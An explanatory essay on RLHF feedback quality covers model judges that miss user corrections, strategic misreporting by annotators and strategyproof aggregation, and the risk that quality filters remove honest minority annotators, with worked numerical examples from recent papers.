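These experiments used only simulated users, so they don't establish how often real people would reward such behaviour. But they show that the number of misleading ratings can be a poor measure of the danger, since the average user would notice nothing wrong.

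### What a model judge misses

The SafetyMix filters and the judge in Williams and colleagues' experiments both rely on a model to decide which feedback counts, and there is evidence that this can discard some of the most useful feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had criticised an answer. They first used a model to exclude complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

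A language model then revised each answer twice, with and without the user's comment. A large model fixed 89% of the problems with the comment and 70% without it. A small model fixed 53% with the comment and 26% without it. The users had evidently noticed many problems that the models missed.

Next, they selected the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem. A stronger model compared the two revisions without seeing the comment, and could choose either or call it a tie. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

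These percentages are uncertain because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a score of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a second test with errors they had planted in good answers, where agreement was 0.81. The user comments in this test were simulated but still helped both models, and the judge chose the fixed answer in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one.

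In a further test, the large model judged the small model's revisions of answers with planted errors. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the same error without a comment, but only 72.2% of the time when it needed one. Models therefore seem to be worse at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves.

A filter that treats disagreement with a model as a sign of bad faith has a serious problem, because the model may be wrong. Suppose a cardiologist repeatedly gives a thumbs down to a chatbot's mistakes about heart drugs. If the classifier has the same misconceptions, it will disagree with most of these ratings, and a user-level filter may remove everything the cardiologist has contributed. The filter would then be most likely to exclude experts on the subjects where the system most needs them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied written comments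 and did not test such a filter, so the size of this problem is unknown.

People could check the disputed ratings instead. Ju and colleagues mention asking trusted users to settle such cases, as Wikipedia's editors do with vandalism. If a classifier contradicted 20% of BlenderBot 3's 94,428 ratings, people would have to check about 19,000, fewer than the 22,928 labels that crowdworkers supplied for the reward model. But a crowdworker without medical training would be no better than the classifier at judging the cardiologist's complaint, so the developer would also have to send each dispute to someone who knows the subject.

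## What if people misreport their preferences to steer the result?

A competent, well-meaning annotator may still give misleading answers because the system will combine their answers with other people's. Suppose a developer asks three people how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Ana wants 6, Ben wants 4 and Cleo wants 2, so if they all answer truthfully, the average is 4. If Ana says 10 instead, the average rises to 5.3, closer to the 6 she wants.

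A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof, but the average is not. The median is 4 whether Ana reports her true preference of 6 or exaggerates to 10, and she can change it only by saying less than 4, which moves it further from 6.

### A worked example

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to RLHF. It describes each answer by a list of features and each annotator by a list of weights. The learner calculates an annotator's value for an answer by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.

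One of their examples has two features, which we can think of as detail and humour. Ana's weights are (1, 0), so she wants detail and doesn't care about humour. Ben's are (½, ½). Answer A has features (½, ½) and answer B has (¾, 0). The learner uses MaxMin-RLHF, which scores each answer by the lower of the two annotators' values and picks the answer with the highest score.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
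|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower value if both are truthful | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Ana's value if she reports (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower value after Ana's false report | 0 | 0.375 |

If Ana and Ben both report truthfully, the learner picks A. If Ana pretends to dislike humour, it picks B, which raises her true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's from 0.5 to 0.375.

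Adding up the values doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. If Ben's weights are (0, 1), A has a total of 1 and B has 0.75. When Ana pretends to dislike humour, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and the learner picks B, so the true total drops from 1 to 0.75.

A single annotator can do far more damage. Suppose the learner accepts values of up to 10. Nine annotators each value A at 1 and B at 0, while Ana values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also contains many emoji, which nobody cares about. If Ana claims to love emoji, raising her reported value for B to 10, B beats A by 10 to 9 and the true total value falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can cause an almost total loss in this way. Their example requires everyone else's preferences to be weak compared with the maximum the learner accepts.

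### Exaggerating through comparisons

Annotators usually compare answers instead of reporting weights, but they can still exaggerate by choosing their preferred answer more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick an answer they value 1 point more only 73% of the time, so picking it every time makes the gap look much larger.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when a developer pools everyone's labels, exaggerating their preferences always benefits an annotator, and exaggerating more always benefits them more. If Ana supplies a tenth of the labels, always picking her preferred answer raises that answer's share of the labels by 2.7 percentage points. The proof assumes that values are weighted sums of features, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, and that the model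 later faces the same mix of questions as the annotators did.

Each of Ana's labels is true, since she does prefer that answer, and many people probably always pick the answer they prefer without thinking about strategy. If all annotators did this, the advantage would disappear. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF is then strategyproof, because nobody can be more decisive than anyone else.

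That result covers choices between two answers at a time. When a developer uses comparisons to find the best of several answers, an annotator can sometimes get a result they prefer by labeling falsely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that a reward model fitted to people with different preferences implicitly works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Suppose three annotators each compare every pair of four answers. Ana and Ben rank them A, B, C, D, while Cleo ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If Cleo pretends to like A least, A wins only six, and B comes first even though two of the three annotators prefer A.

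### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof RLHF method with k annotators will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible average value. They show that every election can be written as an RLHF problem, then apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must let one fixed voter decide. A rule that uses chance may also pick the deciding voter at random or choose between two options fixed in advance.

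Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. Picking the second choice gives an average value of 0.99, but letting any one annotator decide gives an average of 0.1. Choosing between two fixed answers also fails if both are bad.

Wojtowicz and colleagues examined a rule that answers each question as a randomly selected annotator would. Nobody gains by lying, because an annotator's preference matters only when that annotator is selected. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel, so it can do very badly if a few people care intensely and most have a slight preference the other way. Real disagreements may be less extreme than this.

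In calculations using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas over whom a vehicle should save, this rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. Some people in the chatbot data would have been worse off under the rule than with answers picked at random, but this was also true of ordinary RLHF. The calculations assume that the choices in these datasets were honest.

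### Taking the median of each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the impossibility result by restricting the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's comparisons, to estimate that person's weight on each feature.
2. Calculate how far each estimate could plausibly be from the truth. More comparisons make this margin smaller.
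3. Take the median of the annotators' weights, separately for each feature. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score every policy using whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The crucial assumption is that a policy can set each feature independently, so adding humour never leaves less room for detail. The best policy then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative, regardless of the median's size. If three annotators' weights on humour are −2, −1 and 2, the median is −1 and the chatbot avoids humour, even if the third annotator reports 30 instead of 2.

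With probability at least 1 − δ, annotator i can gain no more from misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and C is a constant. The number κ_i is larger if the annotator's comparisons tell the learner little about some of the policies it might choose. If the learner knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the gain would be zero. With estimates, an error can reverse the sign of a weight near zero, so an annotator may exaggerate slightly to make sure that the learner gets the sign right.

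With a hundred times as many features, each annotator must make about a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Having more features also makes them more likely to depend on each other, which can bring back the incentive to lie.

Suppose the learner can only choose between answers A and B from the first example. The weights on detail and humour are (1, 0.4) for Ana, (0.5, 0.6) for Ben and (0.5, 0.1) for Cleo. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so A scores 0.45, B scores 0.375, and the learner picks A. Although Ana likes humour and B has none, she slightly prefers B for its extra detail. B is worth 0.75 to her, compared with 0.70 for A. If she pretends to dislike humour, its median weight falls to 0.1, A's score falls to 0.3, and the learner picks B.

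The median can also ignore a minority's strong preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. But their proof assumes that the median also approaches the average, which may not happen if preferences are lopsided. If 60% of annotators give humour a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 2, the average is 0.2, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The chatbot would avoid humour even though the group as a whole would benefit from it. The paper includes no experiments, so it is unclear how the method would perform with real annotators.

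### Demonstrators who exaggerate

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people with different preferences. The robot watches each person do a task, infers what they want, and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. A common way to learn from such demonstrations is to match their average features.

Suppose Dana and Eli each clean for ten minutes to show a robot how to divide its time. Dana wants it to spend six of every ten minutes vacuuming, while Eli vacuums for two. If Dana vacuums for six minutes, the robot learns to vacuum for four. If she vacuums for all ten, it learns to vacuum for six, exactly as she wants. In general, demonstrator i does best by making the features of their demonstration as close as possible to

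$$N\phi^*-\sum_{j\neq i}\phi(\tau_j),$$

where N is the number of demonstrators, φ* is what demonstrator i wants the robot's features to be, and φ(τ_j) is what demonstrator j showed. For Dana, this is 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 minutes.

Fickinger and colleagues use a related theorem by Gibbard to show that changing the learning method can't solve this problem in general without the same drawbacks as in voting. They also give an efficient way to calculate the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent manipulation. For this, Dana needs to know what Eli will demonstrate, but even a rough guess would tell her in which direction to exaggerate.

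Their remedy is to learn from demonstrations that have real consequences for the demonstrator. If Dana is cleaning her own home, vacuuming for all ten minutes leaves her with dirty dishes. She then maximises

$$c\,R(\text{her demonstration})+\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{what the robot does})\big],$$

where R is her reward and c is how much she cares about the direct consequences of her demonstration compared with the robot's behaviour. Suppose every outcome is worth a whole number of points from 0 to 10. A demonstration that isn't the best for Dana herself costs her at least 1 point, and it can improve the robot's behaviour by at most 10 points. If c is above 10, she has no reason to mislead the robot. The paper states this condition using the maximum reward for a single action, but in a task with many steps the argument needs the maximum for the whole task.

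Smaller consequences can still help. For a vote with three people and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote strategically falls from 1/3 to 1/9 when c rises from 0 to 1. But in their simulated grid world, the strategic demonstrator had an incentive to be honest only when c was above 100. That condition is hard to meet if a demonstration takes ten minutes and the robot will clean the house for years. The remedy is better suited to systems that learn from people's everyday work than to paid annotation, where the answers people choose rarely affect them.

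### Do people actually do this?

People do change their behaviour to influence algorithms. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) gives the example of Uber drivers who coordinated the times they logged on and off to affect the app's surge pricing.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) also offers experimental evidence, from five studies using the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the payouts were between $1 and $6.

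These participants taught the AI something different from how people otherwise played, but they seem to have been promoting fairness rather than exaggerating to offset other people's answers. The experiments show that people will change their behaviour to shape an AI, but they don't measure how often paid annotators misreport their preferences. Annotators may not know how a developer combines their labels, or care about the result.

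The experiments also suggest that a small bonus for honesty may not influence someone who is willing to give up money to shape the system. This could weaken the payment schemes that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes, which can encourage honest answers even when nobody can check them against a known truth.

### Why reliability estimates can miss it

A strategic annotator can look more reliable than an honest one. Suppose Ana agrees with everyone else on most questions but exaggerates every difference between answers threefold. When one answer seems better to her by 1 point, she picks it 95% of the time instead of 73%. A learner that estimates trust weights would give her about three times the weight of an equally skilled honest annotator. She can then use this extra influence on the few questions where she disagrees with the others.

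Known-answer questions would not expose her either, because she has no reason to lie when the right answer is clear. Cleo's false ranking is easier to notice because it contradicts the other annotators on more comparisons. But it is internally consistent, and someone who honestly disliked answer A would give the same labels.

Estimating reliability from the labels can also undermine a strategyproof method. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee for randomly selected annotators holds only if annotators' answers can't affect their own chances of being selected. If a developer bases these chances on trust weights estimated from the labels, an annotator can raise their own chance by answering more decisively. Setting the weights beforehand, using a separate test of skill, would avoid this.

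To find out whether strategic answers are common, a developer could randomly divide annotators into two groups and tell only one group that its labels will train a model. A difference between the groups' answers would show that people were adjusting them, but not which people did so. Telling the same people halfway through that their labels no longer count would be less informative, because participants in the WashU experiments continued to behave differently after learning that they were no longer training an AI.

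## How can a filter tell bad faith from honest disagreement?

Suppose 100 annotators label 50 jokes as offensive or acceptable. They all agree on 30. On the other 20, which are about religion, 80 annotators always answer "offensive" and 20 always answer "acceptable". A method that assumes each joke has one true label will treat the majority answer as correct and estimate that the 20 annotators in the minority are right about only 60% of the jokes. A filter that requires 75% accuracy then removes them all, and the remaining labels show no disagreement.

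If the developer asks only about the religious jokes, the 20 dissenters score 0%, which is worse than guessing. A learner with signed trust weights would treat them as hostile and reverse their labels, turning 20 votes for "acceptable" into 20 more for "offensive". More labels would only increase the learner's confidence that the dissenters are wrong.

The dissenters may have a different sense of humour. They could also be saboteurs who agreed on their answers beforehand, or people exaggerating to pull the result their way. All three groups could produce exactly the same labels, so the developer needs a reason beyond the labels to keep or remove them.

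Researchers use such filters even when they are studying disagreement. POPQUORN is a dataset of 45,000 labels from 1,484 people, collected to study how annotators' characteristics affect their answers. According to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), the dataset's creators removed annotators who scored very low on MACE, a method that estimates competence from the labels alone. They wanted to remove random noise, and may mostly have done so, but MACE could also give a low score to someone with unusual opinions.

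### What the annotators are for

Whether the 20 dissenters belong in the data depends on why the developer asked them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide because they represent the public. The table applies these roles to a dissenting fifth of the annotators.

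| What annotators are for | What the dissent means | Does it justify removing the dissenters? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | They are not applying the designers' standard | Yes, if they keep departing from it |
| Giving evidence about a fact | They may be mistaken, or may know something the others don't | Sometimes, if they lack the relevant knowledge |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | About a fifth of the community may agree with them | No |
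| Deciding with authority | They voted the other way | No |

Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT project as "extension" because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. On that view, it made sense to choose applicants who agreed with them. Anthropic's project counts as "evidence" because its annotators interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

Coyne mainly warns against mixing conflicting roles. A developer who selects annotators for agreeing with the designers can't claim that the annotators' answers represent the public. If the system later causes harm, that claim would make the annotators seem partly responsible for decisions the developer controlled.

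When annotators have authority, Coyne advises against comparing their labels with the designers' answers or with each other's. Taken literally, this advice makes it hard to remove someone who clicks at random. But a person who hasn't read a joke has expressed no view about it, so removing that person is compatible with all three roles. Designers can check whether annotators are paying attention, without testing their opinions, by asking a question such as "Does this joke mention a priest?"

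Even when annotators are judging a question of fact, removing a minority often achieves little. If 100 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, an 80–20 split favours the majority's answer by about 37 billion to 1. That answer wins whether or not the developer removes the 20. But if the 80 all read the same false article, their agreement is weak evidence, and the 20 may be the only sign of the error.

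It can also be hard to tell who has the relevant knowledge. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, reports that experts who assess simplified texts often overestimate how much people with intellectual disabilities understand. A filter that kept only annotators who agreed with the experts could remove the readers the texts are written for.

Coyne recommends treating different qualities separately. The designers' taste could settle a chatbot's tone, the community's views could settle what is offensive, and knowledgeable annotators could settle drug doses. Somebody still has to classify each question, and people may disagree about that too. For example, Coyne would let the public decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, while accepting that who won is a matter of fact.

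### Why honest people look inconsistent

Many honest people, unlike the 20 dissenters, don't give the same answers every time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places annotators' answers on a spectrum. It runs from "non-attitudes", which people give because someone asked and not because they have an opinion, through preferences they construct on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, to settled preferences, which survive a change of wording or a delay. The paper also has a category for measurement failures, such as a misread task.

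To place an answer on this spectrum, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, or change the order of the options. The developer can also ask several questions about the same value and check whether the answers are consistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' answers out of 100, the researchers found 683 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs (20%). But only 65 of those 136 pairs contained the same answer twice, and people have good reason to score different answers differently.

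The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all identical. One person had scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of measurement and one as a real but unsettled preference. This classification depends on their view of which content could support a preference. For example, a person might have given the greeting 10 points because they had seen a friendlier one.

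In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The prompts included three pairs that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. When the same person rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the reworded version at 0.

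Feedback can also change because the learner has changed. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, the workers rewarded or punished the dog on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly for some workers, all right for others, and well for the rest. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. The table shows the average feedback for the first step of that round.

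| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback for the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| All right | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The workers praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

where Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the value of what the learner usually does there. An action worth 5 points gets +3 if the learner usually earns 2, and −3 if it usually earns 8. A filter that ignored the dog's history would conclude that these workers contradicted each other, although they may all have applied the same sensible standard. Annotators who join a chatbot project early could likewise rate an answer higher than people who join after the chatbot has improved. A developer can allow for this by recording which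 version of the system each person saw.

People may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Both would pass a repeat test. The developer would do better to clarify the instructions than to dismiss either of them.

### Did the filter remove noise or a group?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points.

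According to the paper's appendix, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by only about 6.6 points. The appendix also describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Panels from the more consistent half reversed the judgement of panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

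Removing the less consistent annotators made the data more accurate if they were answering almost at random, but it removed a point of view if they were simply more permissive. Random answers would pull ratings towards the middle of the scale, so these annotators should have rated dangerous prompts lower than other people did and harmless prompts higher. More permissive annotators should have rated both kinds lower. Comparing the two halves' ratings of plainly harmless prompts would therefore help to show which explanation is right.

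The paper measures inconsistency by comparing the variation in a person's ratings within a theme with that person's random baseline, without using repeated questions. This method makes the second explanation more plausible than it first appears.

Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every prompt about violence and 10 to every prompt about money. These ratings don't vary within a theme, so the annotator looks perfectly consistent. A second annotator gives 90 to the 40% of prompts that ask for usable instructions, whatever the theme, and 10 to the rest. These ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes, which the measure counts as a sign of having no stable preferences, even though the second annotator may be the more careful one. If half of the prompts are about violence, the second annotator's average rating is also lower, at 42 compared with 50. The measure could therefore make permissive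 people look inconsistent even if nobody answered carelessly.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, which supports the noise explanation. This is evidence that the filter didn't remove a demographic group, though a sample of 97 annotators can't rule out small effects. The filter could still have removed people with permissive opinions, since they could be spread evenly across ages, sexes and parties. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

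Other checks can also exclude permissive raters. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected ratings of AI-generated images, flagged anyone who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times, because a careless rater could pass the other checks by choosing it repeatedly. The researchers then reviewed each flagged rater's work by hand and could keep those who had written thoughtful comments. Without this review, they would have treated sincere opinions as a sign of low effort.

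### Which groups lose people

There is little direct evidence on whether quality filters remove some demographic groups more than others. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest figures. It applied CrowdTruth, which scores raters by how much they agree with others, to two datasets of offensive or toxic online comments. CrowdTruth removed 12 Republican-leaning raters, three Democrats and two Independents from one dataset, and eight or nine raters from each group in the other.

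These are counts, not rates, so a group could lose more people because it supplied more raters. In both datasets, the Republican-leaning raters also agreed less with each other than the Democrats or Independents did, so the filter may have removed careless people or people with varied opinions rather than a group with one shared view. Still, developers should check who is being removed, because the same filter can affect groups evenly in one dataset and unevenly in another.

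More recent datasets seldom allow such a check. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets in which people judge how good arguments are. The datasets' creators mostly chose annotators for expertise, language skills or consistency with experts, and only occasionally reported the annotators' backgrounds. *The Consensus Trap* calls data cleaning "a secondary site of erasure" and cites evidence that automated filters disproportionately exclude LGBTQ+ people and older women, though that evidence concerns the content the filters removed, not the annotators.

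### Safer filters and what they cost

Asking people the same question twice separates guessing from stable disagreement. Suppose each person answers 20 two-option questions twice, and the developer requires at least 15 matching pairs of answers. Only about 2% of guessers would pass, compared with 93% of people who repeat their answers 85% of the time. The 20 dissenters from the joke example would all pass.

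Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, so with 5% of items repeated, each person must label 300 to 400 items before the test is reliable. They also suggest placing at least 20 other items between repeats so that people don't answer from memory, though a saboteur who follows a fixed rule would still pass.

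Another option is to score people only on questions with settled answers. The dissenters score 100% on the 30 jokes that everyone agreed about, so the filter keeps them. This takes little work if the developer already has such questions but, like all known-answer tests, it is weak on close calls. The developer also needs a reason besides majority agreement to consider a question settled, or the answer key will just be the majority's opinions again.

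Developers can also ask annotators to explain their choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a dataset meant to capture varied preferences, required a written explanation for 28% of choices in the main phase. It removed people for repeated poor explanations, copied text or suspected use of AI. Someone with an unusual preference could stay by explaining it well. However, writing explanations takes time, and the check may penalise people who have clear opinions but write badly.

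Instead of comparing everyone with the majority, a learner can first look for groups. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, do this for robots that learn from people's comparisons. Their method calculates a weight v_i for each user i from the pattern of who tends to agree with whom. It then combines the labels for comparison x_k as

$$\hat y_k=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i v_i f_i(x_k)\right),$$

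where f_i(x_k) is +1 if user i prefers the first recording and −1 if the user prefers the second. Users who usually agree get weights with the same sign.

Chhan and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot with 15 simulated users. Eleven wanted it to move forward fast, and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, a cutoff of roughly zero on the weights separated the two groups. With 110 users who wanted speed and 40 who wanted height, a standard clustering method found two groups without the researchers setting the number in advance. When they combined the labels within each group, about 1% of the smaller group's combined labels were wrong, and none of the larger group's were.

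Finding a minority does not protect it, though. In the formula, a negative weight reverses a user's labels, so labels from users who want height count as extra votes for speed unless the developer treats the groups separately. Chhan and colleagues leave open how best to do that.

The groups also became indistinguishable later in training, because the robot's faster runs were by then also its higher ones, so both groups preferred the same recordings. A developer who looked for minorities using only comparisons like these would find none. The method also requires everyone to label every comparison, so having 150 people judge 100 pairs takes 15,000 labels. The experiments used only simulated people.

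The method also cannot determine a group's motives, because the calculation is the same whether the group is hostile or honest. Its inventors showed that the weights could expose a "cartel", a small group trying to steer the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues use the same weights but redefine the cartel as a minority that consistently differs from the majority.

A developer can also keep the spread of views instead of choosing one answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train an automated judge to predict what share of people would prefer each of two answers. If the judge predicts a share p and a person's choice is y (1 or 0), the judge's reward is

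$$1-(p-y)^2.$$

When 80% of people choose 1, predicting 0.8 scores 0.84 on average, while predicting 1 scores 0.80. The judge therefore scores best by predicting the true split, even if each training question has only one label. With the same number of labels, training on 50,000 questions with one label each gave better predictions than training on 5,000 questions with ten each.

The best judge's mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 28 percentage points. Some of this error comes from estimating the true shares from only ten votes, but the judge still could not reliably distinguish an 80–20 split from an even one. The votes also came from a language model playing different characters, so the results don't show how well the judge would predict real people's disagreements.

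Some developers instead drop contested items. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not agree on them. Each comparison came with an explicit criterion, so disagreement was more likely to indicate a bad question than it would be in a dataset of open-ended opinions.

### When a developer should filter anyway

Suppose the 20 dissenters reward answers that explain how to secretly track a former partner's phone. They give the same answers when asked twice, pass every attention check and explain their reasons clearly. Every safeguard that protects people who like religious jokes would protect these dissenters too. The two groups differ in what they want, and a reliability score does not measure whether that is acceptable.

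Someone therefore has to judge the content of annotators' preferences. In Coyne's view, even annotators with authority must make judgements that count as reasonable views of what is harmful. Coyne also suggests that it may be desirable for developers to remain responsible, so that somebody answers for the harm a system does.

Firm limits matter more when a developer tries harder to include minorities. If a system follows the majority, the 80 will usually outvote the 20 on phone tracking. But if it learns a separate reward for each group, it will learn to give the 20 what they want.

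A developer can rule out certain outcomes instead of excluding certain people. The system could refuse to help anyone track a former partner, however annotators vote, while still learning from the 20 annotators about jokes or writing style. If those 20 also gave false answers to factual questions, the developer would have a separate reason to remove them.

Rules like this can also silence people unfairly. A developer who regards homosexuality as harmful could use such a rule to block supportive answers to gay teenagers. Coyne discusses an alternative, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and a language model applies them. This gives the developer less control over which minorities the system overrules, but someone must still choose the group.
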